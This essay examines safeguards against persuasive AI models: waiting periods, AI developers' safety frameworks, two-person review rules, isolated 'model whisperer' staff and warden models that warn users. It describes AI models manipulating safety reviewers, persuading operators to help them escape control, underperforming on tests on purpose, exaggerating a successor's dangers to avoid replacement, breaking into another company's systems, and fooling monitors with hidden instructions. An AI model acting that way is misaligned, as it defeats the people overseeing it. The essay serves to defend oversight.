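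Few customers cancel, though. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of businesses that must let customers cancel within three days, mostly home-improvement contractors. Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses, and 155 said they gave customers the required notice. Of these 155, 35 per cent said customers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29 per cent said fewer than 1 per cent did. Only 3 per cent said a tenth or more of their customers cancelled.

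The survey included no pure door-to-door sellers, who are now rare, and nearly nine in ten of the businesses would not answer. The businesses that answered may treat their customers better than average. But two surveys for the FTC in 1981 found much the same. In one, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers and found nobody who had used the rule. In the other, sellers reported that customers cancelled an average of 0.3 per cent of contracts within three days.

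Many customers were satisfied. Others may have had too little information to change their minds, since 82 per cent of the buyers in the 1981 consumer survey said their goods arrived after the three days had run out. Similarly, Sovern says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) that people often realise too late that they want to get out. The EU's 14-day period normally starts when the goods arrive, which largely avoids this problem.

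Whether sellers mention the right aloud also matters. Among those who gave only a written notice, 53 per cent said that customers never cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also talked about it. One seller told Sovern's assistants that he avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

A cancellation right that people seldom use may still do some good. In Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says sellers may be offering better deals because they know customers can back out, or the rule may be doing nothing. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered his question about costs said the rule had cost them little or nothing.

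### How long AI persuasion lasts

A wait of a few days may not be enough to undo AI persuasion, because some of the effect can last for months. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their experiments on political opinions, and 2,782 of them answered. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

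Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

Most procedures can't wait months, so the first few weeks matter more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot was instructed to present social media favourably, which moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later.

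| What the AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Views on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Political opinions, 2025 study | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Political opinions, 2026 study | 5–10 months | 14% |

None of these studies measured opinions after three days, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose that 39 per cent of the effect, the middle of the one-month range, is left after 30 days. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, the share left after *t* days is

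0.39^(t/30),

which gives 91 per cent after three days and 64 per cent after two weeks. A constant rate can't be right in the long run, however, because it would leave practically nothing after ten months. A curve that drops quickly and then flattens out, such as

(1 + t)^(−0.274),

also reaches 39 per cent after 30 days. It leaves 68 per cent after three days, 48 per cent after two weeks and 21 per cent after ten months. On either curve, about two-thirds or more of the effect survives a three-day pause.

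Some changes of mind last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking to an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that an AI conversation made participants more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect had not faded after 14 days. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested chatbots that argued for different moral principles. After two weeks, the shift towards following moral rules had partly faded, but the shift towards judging actions by their results had not detectably faded. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found changes that lasted about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the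 follow-up.

Other effects fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking to a chatbot for up to ten minutes shifted people's priorities towards their own interests, but the effect had weakened by the next task. The chatbot had not been told to push anyone in a particular direction. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the effect of a voice conversation on party preference was only 0.8 per cent a week later.

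Approvers may think harder than survey participants do, but an approver persuaded by an AI model will probably still be persuaded three days later. A short wait is therefore useful mainly because it gives other people time to check the decision.

### Conditions for a useful delay

The theft from Drift was possible partly because approvals took effect immediately, but a delay would have helped only if someone had used the time.

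The persuader has to stay away during the wait. A door-to-door seller leaves, but an AI model built into the office software remains available. If the approver takes a doubt back to the model, a second conversation may restore any persuasive effect that has faded since the first. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. In their field experiment, Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of passing remarks built up over eight weeks, but full conversations may differ. An organisation could let the model present its arguments before the wait begins, then allow it only to answer reviewers' questions in writing, on the shared record.

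Someone should also have the job of examining each pending decision. If ten colleagues are free to examine it and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that anyone does is only 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. One person with a clear duty to examine it might do so nearly every time. That person should not have talked to the persuader, and should check the facts at their source.

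A waiting period should last until the check is finished. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that a background check on a gun buyer under US federal law normally takes minutes, but the sale goes ahead by default if the check takes more than three business days. Under such a rule, a persuader benefits from slowing the reviewer down, and an AI model can do this by quickly producing a thousand pages of supporting documents. It is safer to let the request lapse if the reviewer has not finished in time. A reviewer could then block a sound decision by doing nothing, so someone else must be able to take over the review.

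Cancelling should also be easier than confirming. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was subjectively better. About 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to go ahead. Sovern describes a 1970 model law under which people who bought something away from the seller's premises would owe nothing unless they later confirmed the purchase in writing. An approver who has to sign again after three days must at least consider the decision twice. But the persuasion will probably still have most of its effect by then, so a second signature from the same person does not replace a reviewer.

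People must not be able to waive their own waiting period, because anyone who can talk them into a decision can probably talk them into skipping the wait as well. One business in Sovern's survey told customers that they could give up their right to cancel and have the work start immediately, and Sovern wondered whether that was legal. The British committee that proposed cooling-off periods in 1962 foresaw that a salesman might also lie about the order of events. An organisation can prevent this by recording the start of each wait in software that the persuader can't alter.

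People can also get around a delay. In Arnold and Priestley's study, waiting periods had the largest effect on suicides in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, according to ICPSR. Just as someone might avoid a delay by crossing a state border, someone in a company might avoid one by splitting a large payment into several small ones, so the rule should count related payments together.

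### Real and invented emergencies

Some decisions can't wait, so the model law of 1970 made an exception for customers who asked for goods or credit "without delay in an emergency". Someone with a burst pipe needs that exception, but a dishonest plumber would also try to use it.

Whether to allow exceptions to a waiting period depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a company holds large payments for three days. Twenty times a year a payment is truly urgent, and holding it costs £5,000, or £100,000 a year in total. If each false emergency that gets through costs £1 million, letting urgent payments skip the wait saves money only if fewer than one false emergency gets through every ten years. The company's past experience is a poor guide to that rate, because persuaders will start to claim emergencies once they learn that it works. A hospital, by contrast, would allow an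 exception for a drug that a patient needs within the hour.

The choice is easier when the urgent step can be undone. An official can shut down a leaking chemical plant at once and take a week to decide whether it may restart.

If the urgent step is irreversible, the organisation can speed up the check instead of dropping it. It could keep a reviewer on call who has had no contact with the persuader and can do the most important checks within an hour. If a model generates a warning that a supplier will stop deliveries tonight unless the company pays, the reviewer can phone the supplier. The reviewer, not the approver, should decide whether the emergency is real.

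Even a reviewer may give in to time pressure, so someone should look at every claimed emergency afterwards and record whether the danger was real. If one adviser's warnings prove false far more often than other advisers' warnings, the company can stop letting that adviser's requests skip the wait.

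## Rules that AI developers set in advance

Pre-commitment means deciding in advance how to make a later decision, so that arguments heard at the time count for less. A waiting period, by contrast, gives people time to reconsider after a persuader has made a case. Leading AI companies have tried pre-commitment in their safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do once a model reaches a stated level of capability.

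### Why people tie their own hands

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax so they can sail past safely, and tie him to the mast so he can listen without acting on what he hears. He tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the model case of pre-commitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster later grew more doubtful about applying the story to politics, where the people who write a constitution mostly bind others. Companies have a further problem, since a board that adopts a rule can usually repeal it.

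The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a negotiator can gain from having less authority. Suppose a law fixes a government's position in trade talks, and the legislature won't meet in time to change it. The other side could convince the negotiator and still get no concession, so it has little reason to try.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that sensible decisions made one at a time can lead to a bad result even when nobody is deceived. A government may not want houses on a flood plain, but once people live there, its best choice is to build flood defences. People foresee this and build the houses. A ban on building would have prevented this. A promise never to build defences would not have worked, because everyone expects the government to give in to a good argument later. Kydland and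 Prescott suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years, which would make it hard to rewrite them in response to immediate circumstances.

Paul Milgrom added a reason to refuse appeals in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988). Employees spend working time lobbying their managers. When a decision matters a lot to employees but little to the firm, such as who gets which desk, the firm can gain by following a fixed rule instead of hearing arguments, even if the rule sometimes gives a worse result. The case for refusing appeals is weaker for AI safety, where a wrong decision may seriously harm the company and the public.

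### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic works under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules for the most dangerous capabilities, and the April 2025 version appears to still be in force. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law.

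| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a model may go ahead | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who handles changes to the rules | The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department oversees changes to the governance framework, and two boards see the important ones | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review them |
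| Persuasion or manipulation | No threshold of its own | A listed risk, but with no defined levels | One "exploratory" level |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and they have wide discretion. OpenAI tests models against scores it has set beforehand, but the final finding is a "holistic judgment". Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold but staff conclude it is still far from the critical level, they may move that threshold.

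Anthropic gives several of these powers to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about models jointly with the CEO, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that the company has broken it. As checks on the officer, employees can send a report to another executive, complaints about the officer can go to a board member, and at least 200 employees see the full risk report. But the officer is a member of staff, and may be no more independent of the CEO than a defence secretary is of the president.

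### What the companies changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the version dated 14 May, the company also decided that its next security standard need not withstand sophisticated insiders. It first applied that standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse when a company relaxes a rule a week before first applying it.

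In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

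The new policy also relies more on argument. Anthropic found that listing the safeguards future models would need was too rigid, so it now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. This makes sense when the technology is changing quickly, but it requires someone to judge whether an argument is convincing, rather than an inspector to check a list of safeguards item by item.

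Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create "forcing functions", which would make companies work urgently on reducing risks. But as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a rule puts less pressure on staff to get safeguards ready if they expect the company to change the rule when the safeguards aren't ready. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, nevertheless concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, though it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

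In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, promising a sharper focus on specific risks, and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It argued that the risks of persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI planned to restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and to watch for violations after release.

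In his essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing. A reader commented that ordinary human motives could explain the changes, but wondered whether AI persuasion or deception had influenced some of them. The reader offered no evidence, but an outsider who saw only the new rules and the official reasons would have no way to check whether this had happened.

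The 2025 revision also loosened the conditions for release. Fortune reports that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new rules, it could release a "high-risk" model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical-risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

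In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding to the risk of severe harm. To study this, Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes before and after they talk to a model and compares the results with those of a group that used no AI. Version 3.1 of the framework keeps the level, though Google still calls it exploratory. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement overall, but finds its new governance section thin and its accountability to outsiders limited.

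Google and OpenAI define manipulation mainly as something people might use a model to do to the public. Google doesn't require safeguards against it when only its own staff use the model. A model that talked a Google safety reviewer into approving its release would fit better under the company's rules on misaligned models, which cover the ability to get around oversight. Anthropic comes closer to addressing this case by warning that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be good at manipulating the evidence, so reviewers should consider that key evidence may be unreliable.

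### How a persuader can get around a rule

If a rule bars a company from releasing a model above a threshold without certain safeguards, there is little point in arguing that the company should release it anyway. A persuader can argue instead that the model is below the threshold, that an exception applies, or that the company should change the rule.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on interpretation. A model that reaches it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on that model. One way to reach the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of AI. In July 2026 Anthropic interpreted this to mean that the threshold would not be met if AI had greatly sped up its research but progress stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed. Its reason was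 that the rule was meant to detect acceleration. That reading is reasonable, but someone who wanted to avoid outside review would also have had a strong reason to prefer it.

Exceptions often depend on claims about rivals. Google may accept more risk if a competitor's model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards. This is reasonable up to a point, because withholding one of two equally dangerous models may prevent little harm. But a company can't easily check what a competitor's model can do, and it will be tempted to believe claims that let it proceed. Anthropic guards against this by requiring both its board and the Trust to approve the risk report if such a comparison plays a major part in the case for going ahead.

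Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened it. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But if a persuader had a 5 per cent chance of getting a harmful change into each version, the chance of succeeding at least once in five versions would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

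A persuader's overall chance of success also rises with each way around a rule, such as getting people to reinterpret it, grant an exception or amend it. If each of these three has an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent. Adding more approvers to the release decision won't reduce that figure if they have to accept the changed rule.

An AI model may already contribute to some of these arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A review under the model's name is much less worrying than hidden influence on the tests, because readers can discount it. They should treat it like a submission from any party with an interest in the result.

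### Triggers, judges and amendments

A measurable trigger leaves staff less to argue about. If safeguards start when a model solves 60 per cent of a fixed set of problems, staff can compare two numbers, as a launch officer compares two codes. But tests go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI lists the ability to underperform subtly when asked among the abilities of models at its lowest level of concern for loss of control.

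A one-way trigger avoids part of this problem. A high score would start the safeguards automatically, but a low score would not be enough to rule them out. OpenAI did something similar with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. It tightened its safeguards before it knew for certain, and confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Someone who wanted to avoid the safeguards in August would have had to show that Astra lacked the capability, not just raise doubts about the tests.

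Outside reviewers help interpret the rules, provided they don't depend on the company. Anthropic's reviewers must not have a financial interest in it or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they are allowed to publish their disagreements. But their review isn't binding, and it usually comes too late. The company sends them the report after the CEO and the officer have approved it, within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. It would be better still to finish them before the CEO and the officer decide.

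Reviewers who read only the company's report may share its mistakes. They need to be able to run some tests themselves, and the company must not be able to withdraw their access to the model if it dislikes the results. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

The people who apply a company's rules also need some protection. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team still exists. Whichever account is correct, a company could weaken a rule without changing its wording by replacing or disbanding the team that applies it.

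Amendments need the most protection, because a single change can affect every later decision. Anthropic's board must approve any change, but the Trust is only consulted. A new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. OpenAI may publish a change to its governance framework up to 30 days after making it, so staff could use the new rule to approve a model before critics could object to the change.

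A company could require the Trust or a similar body to consent to any change that loosens the rules, and delay the change for three months. Stricter rules could take effect at once. The company could also judge each model under the rules in force when its training began, unless later rules were stricter, so that nobody could loosen a rule to help a particular model pass. These provisions need the same protection, or someone trying to persuade the company to loosen a rule would first persuade it to remove them.

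There are also some rules the company can't change. OpenAI can rewrite its governance framework, but it can't repeal the laws the framework is meant to satisfy. Its staff are therefore in a similar position to Schelling's negotiator, at least on the points the law covers. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' arguments for safety are good enough.

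### Limiting an AI adviser that may be hostile

A company can also set rules for an AI adviser before it knows whether to trust the adviser. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) compares two such rules in a mathematical model. In the main example, an institution chooses which patients to treat. It knows what share of each age group would benefit, but only the AI can identify those patients. Treating a patient scores +1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The AI wants either the best result for the institution or the worst.

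The institution can fix the number of patients treated in each group and limit the information the AI receives. Suppose there are 90 patients, 40 of whom would benefit. An AI with full information that must choose 40 people can score +40 if it is friendly and −40 if it is hostile. Halving the quota changes the scores to +20 and −20, so a smaller quota reduces the benefit from a friendly AI as much as the damage from a hostile one.

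Limiting the AI's information can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the AI can still identify patients who are certain to benefit, but cannot single out anyone whose chance of benefiting is below one in three. The institution lets it choose 15 patients. A friendly AI could score +15. A hostile one could at worst choose a group in which 5 benefit and 10 don't, for a score of −5. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

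When most patients would benefit from treatment, the AI's job is to find the few who should not be treated. The institution should therefore let it identify clear harm but limit how well it can identify clear benefit.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that a more cautious institution should leave fewer groups to the AI, and that it should keep the AI longest where its own information is closest to a toss-up. With the scores above, an institution that grew more cautious would stop using the AI first for a group in which 10 per cent benefit, then for one in which 70 per cent do, and last for one in which 44 per cent do.

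By the same logic, a yearly limit on exceptions to a safety framework would reduce the harm from a misleading adviser but also block good exceptions. Controlling what the adviser can learn might do better, but it may be hard to know beforehand how much a capable model can infer from the information it gets. The mathematical model also adds up the results of separate decisions. In Anthropic's trial with expert analysts, each choice was close to a toss-up, but together the choices could move the estimate across the board's threshold. An organisation that left every close call to the same AI could therefore lose control of the overall result.

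### The cost of refusing good arguments

The institution can protect itself completely by ignoring the AI. In the example with 90 patients, it would then treat nobody and score 0 when it could have scored 40. Any rule that ignores persuasive arguments has the same drawback, because some of those arguments are correct.

The cost of refusing every request depends on how well people can tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose a company gets ten requests to relax a safeguard. Eight are sound and would each bring in £1 million, while the other two would each cause £10 million of damage. A reviewer who approves 90 per cent of the sound requests gains the company £7.2 million. If the reviewer also approves 30 per cent of the harmful ones, the expected damage is £6 million, so reviewing requests is better than refusing them all. Refusing them all becomes better once the reviewer approves more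 than 36 per cent of the harmful ones. If a skilled persuader raises that rate to 48 per cent, the expected damage is £9.6 million.

If each harmful request would cause £1 billion of damage, the break-even point falls to 0.36 per cent. Hardly any reviewer could be that reliable, so strict rules seem attractive for catastrophic risks. But the calculation assumes that refusing is safe. Anthropic argued, when it changed its policy, that keeping the old rule might have made a catastrophe more likely by leaving AI development to less careful companies. A strict rule could then cause the harm it was meant to prevent. However, any company under commercial pressure would like to believe this argument, and if it is false, Anthropic gave up its main safeguard because of it. Neither the rule nor Anthropic's confidence in its own reasoning is enough to establish whether the argument is true.

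Rules can also be too weak, so people need to be able to argue for more caution. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Anyone who had asked for more monitoring than the rules required would have been right. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, and that it would extend its framework. OpenAI could not have learned from the incident in this way if it had refused to reconsider its rules.

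It therefore makes sense for a framework to set minimum safeguards and let people quickly add others. But a persuader can exploit caution. A rival might exaggerate a danger to delay a product, and a model that did not want to be replaced might exaggerate the dangers of its successor. Unnecessary delays can also do harm, for example by holding back a model that would help defenders find security flaws.

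A company can delay acting on arguments and still keep most of the value of the good ones. Staff or an AI model could record their case for a looser rule where critics can see it, and outside judges could consider the rule for future models. A sound argument would then take effect three months late, which does much less harm than ignoring it for good.

That doesn't help when the rule itself creates an immediate danger. Ulysses's crew had wax in their ears, so they could not have heard him shout if he had seen a rock ahead. A framework could let outside judges grant a single exception that expires within days. This would need the same precautions against invented emergencies as a waiting period.

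## Procedures for the people who oversee AI systems

The European Union's AI Act contains a two-person rule for one kind of AI system. The rule is in the fifth paragraph of Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. It is the only provision in the Act that sets the number of people who must carry out a check.

### Two people to confirm a match

Under the text on the European Commission's website, an organisation using remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification picks people out at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a list of photographs. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner.

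The rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, but it has a large exception. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. National parliaments can therefore grant exemptions that police forces couldn't grant themselves. Police and border agencies have the most obvious reasons to search crowds for particular people, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

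Suppose a stadium is looking for 20 banned people among 100,000 visitors. The system flags 18 of them, but also one in a thousand of the other visitors, or about 100 people. If one guard checks the matches and wrongly confirms a fifth of the false ones, the stadium turns away 20 innocent visitors. If a second guard must also confirm each match, and makes the same share of mistakes independently, that number would fall to 4. But if each guard confirms 90 per cent of the correct matches, the second check also reduces the number of banned people caught from about 16 to about 15.

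Real guards would probably do worse. The system flags innocent visitors because their faces resemble those of banned people, so a match that fools one guard will often fool the next, even if they never speak. Checking something other than the face, such as the name on the ticket, may help more than having another guard compare the same two photographs.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard a high-risk system's output or halt the system with a stop button. Acting on a match therefore takes two people, but one person is enough to refuse. This is the same combination that came out best in the threshold calculations for cryptocurrency wallets.

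#### Whether "separately" rules out a shared AI adviser

Neither Article 14 nor its explanatory recital, recital 73, mentions the case where both guards read the same AI-written explanation of why two faces match. The recital allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system, and adds that the requirement should not be an unnecessary burden.

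On a narrow reading, the guards comply if each looks at the match and records a decision. A stricter reading requires each guard to check the match rather than merely accept the explanation. The stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better, because the recital justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. But even that reading lets guards consult an adviser if they also check the match themselves, and it would be hard to prove afterwards whether a guard had done so.

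An organisation can act before a court settles this by showing each guard the original images before any score or explanation, and by hiding the first guard's answer from the second. The operator has usually seen the system's answer already, so at least one of the two guards should be someone else who hasn't.

### Protecting the staff who talk to new models

The AI Act's rule is aimed at systems that give wrong answers, whereas the online essay *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* examines how a laboratory could safely work with a model somewhat more persuasive than any human. A model trying to escape its developer's control could break through the computer security or persuade an operator to help. According to the essay, developers have concentrated on security, partly because the same defences keep out thieves.

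Its main recommendation is a new job, the "model whisperer". Only whisperers would talk to a newly trained model until it had passed checks for dangerous persuasiveness, and the developer would have to repeat the checks after modifying the model. Whisperers could not write code for the developer's systems or change anyone's access, and they could never transfer to another job there. The developer would screen them again every few months. If anyone tried to reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or to get other people to talk to the model, the developer would remove them within 24 hours.

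This is separation of duties applied to exposure. A model could completely win over a whisperer and still gain little, because the whisperer has nothing to give it. The essay adds several other measures:

- Whisperers work in pairs and have very different backgrounds. They can't talk to each other directly, and one must approve each of the model's answers before the other sees it.
- They exchange less than one message every four minutes, and take an hour's break after an hour.
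- They begin with text only. Images, audio and video come later, in that order.
- A weaker model rewords the new model's answers. It also rewords what the whisperers write, so that the new model learns less about them.
- The new model keeps no long-term memory of the whisperers.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some support to the limit on pace, because the AI lost its lead when its messages were slower and shorter. But a limit of one message every four minutes is not very restrictive, since a typical conversation in those experiments would take about 24 minutes instead of 14. The essay also sets no limit on length. Fifteen answers an hour, at the AI's average of 294 words, come to about 4,400 words, so a cap on words would probably do more than a cap on messages.

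Rewording by the weaker model could remove flattery and pressure, but a faithful paraphrase would keep the factual claims, which seem to account for much of the persuasion. If the model left out some of those claims, its choices would determine what the whisperers learn.

The essay also suggests hiring people with unusual backgrounds and little or no online presence, because they would be harder for a model to predict. Tailoring messages to individuals made them little more persuasive in the earlier AISI study, but it might have a larger effect if a model could learn far more about a person than their age and politics.

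#### What the proposals assume

The essay assumes that neither people nor software can easily detect persuasion, and that persuasion is gradual, so no single short message could overwhelm a reader. It also assumes "non-infection", meaning that if the model persuades Alice, she can't then persuade Bob by similar means unless she already had that ability.

The scheme depends on non-infection. If a persuaded whisperer can persuade an engineer, denying the whisperer access to the servers no longer helps, because the engineer has access. The essay mentions one possible exception to non-infection, namely information that Alice would feel compelled to share with as many people as possible.

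A much more ordinary failure is also possible. Alice may have been persuasive all along, or Bob may give in to a colleague, as many reluctant officials did in Schikora's bribery experiment. Whisperers also have to report what they find to be of any use, and a persuaded whisperer could write a glowing report in good faith.

The company could reduce this risk by writing the questions before the conversations start and having whisperers answer only those. Somebody else would then make the recommendation. Letting colleagues read the full transcripts would check the whisperers' honesty better but expose more people to the model's arguments.

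The essay reports no tests on people. It says that researchers have no superhuman persuaders to test with and that the best human ones probably cost too much. Instead, it suggests training a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for a person, but it acknowledges that the strong model would probably find tricks that work only on machines.

This obstacle is smaller now that Hackenburg and colleagues have paid champion debaters and found that the AI beat them. Researchers could repeat those conversations with a four-minute interval, a rewording model or a pair of listeners, and measure how much less participants' opinions changed. Testing non-infection would also require the persuaded participants to talk to people who have had no contact with the AI.

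### A second model that warns the user

Persuasion may be easier to detect than assumed. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user when it sees signs of manipulation. The warden can't block anything, and it doesn't see the first model's private reasoning.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI model. In two of the four, chosen at random, the model was an adversary with a hidden goal, and in the others it gave honest help. Some participants also had a warden. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Decisions matched the adversary's goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one.

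| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success rate with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in one of three funds | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| Giving a coding agent access to files | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Choosing a strategy to present to a board | A bold plan that the data did not favour | 38 points |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points |

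The fall in the hiring decision could be due to chance. Each row compares only about 30 conversations with a warden and 30 without, so the differences between rows are uncertain too. The 65.4 per cent figure overstates the adversary's influence, because some people would have chosen the same option without any advice. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a warden, since both groups faced the same adversary.

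The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the model had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Its mistakes did less harm in the file task. Participants who refused an honest request for access to a folder usually did what a careful overseer might do and offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the agent needed.

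Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. The 14 scenarios included an AI asking its safety operator for unrestricted internet access, and a researcher pressing a safety reviewer to release a model despite three unresolved problems. Wardens cut the adversaries' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut it to 13.5 per cent, and one as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8 per cent.

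That is encouraging, because overseers may often have to use older models that they understand well to watch newer ones that they don't. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the simulations are a better guide to which wardens work best than to how much a warden would help a human overseer. They also suggest that the warden has to explain its alerts, since the adversary's success rate was 23 points lower with full explanations than with a bare alert.

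#### Whether the warden becomes the weak point

The warden reads everything the adversary writes, so an adversary that knows about the warden could try to reassure it or hide instructions for it in a message. The experiment did not test this, and the adversary's standard instructions did not mention a warden. The warden had instructions to look for tactics such as false urgency, guilt and claims of authority, but an adviser that calmly keeps recommending the wrong option, as in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, may use none of these.

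A fooled warden may be worse than none if people take the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well. Wachowiak and colleagues found that participants tended to trust the warden, rating their trust at 3.9 out of 5 on average. Suppose the adversary wins 80 per cent of the time when it has fooled the warden, compared with 65.4 per cent when there is no warden. The warden would still reduce the adversary's overall success unless the adversary fooled it in more than about 70 per cent of conversations.

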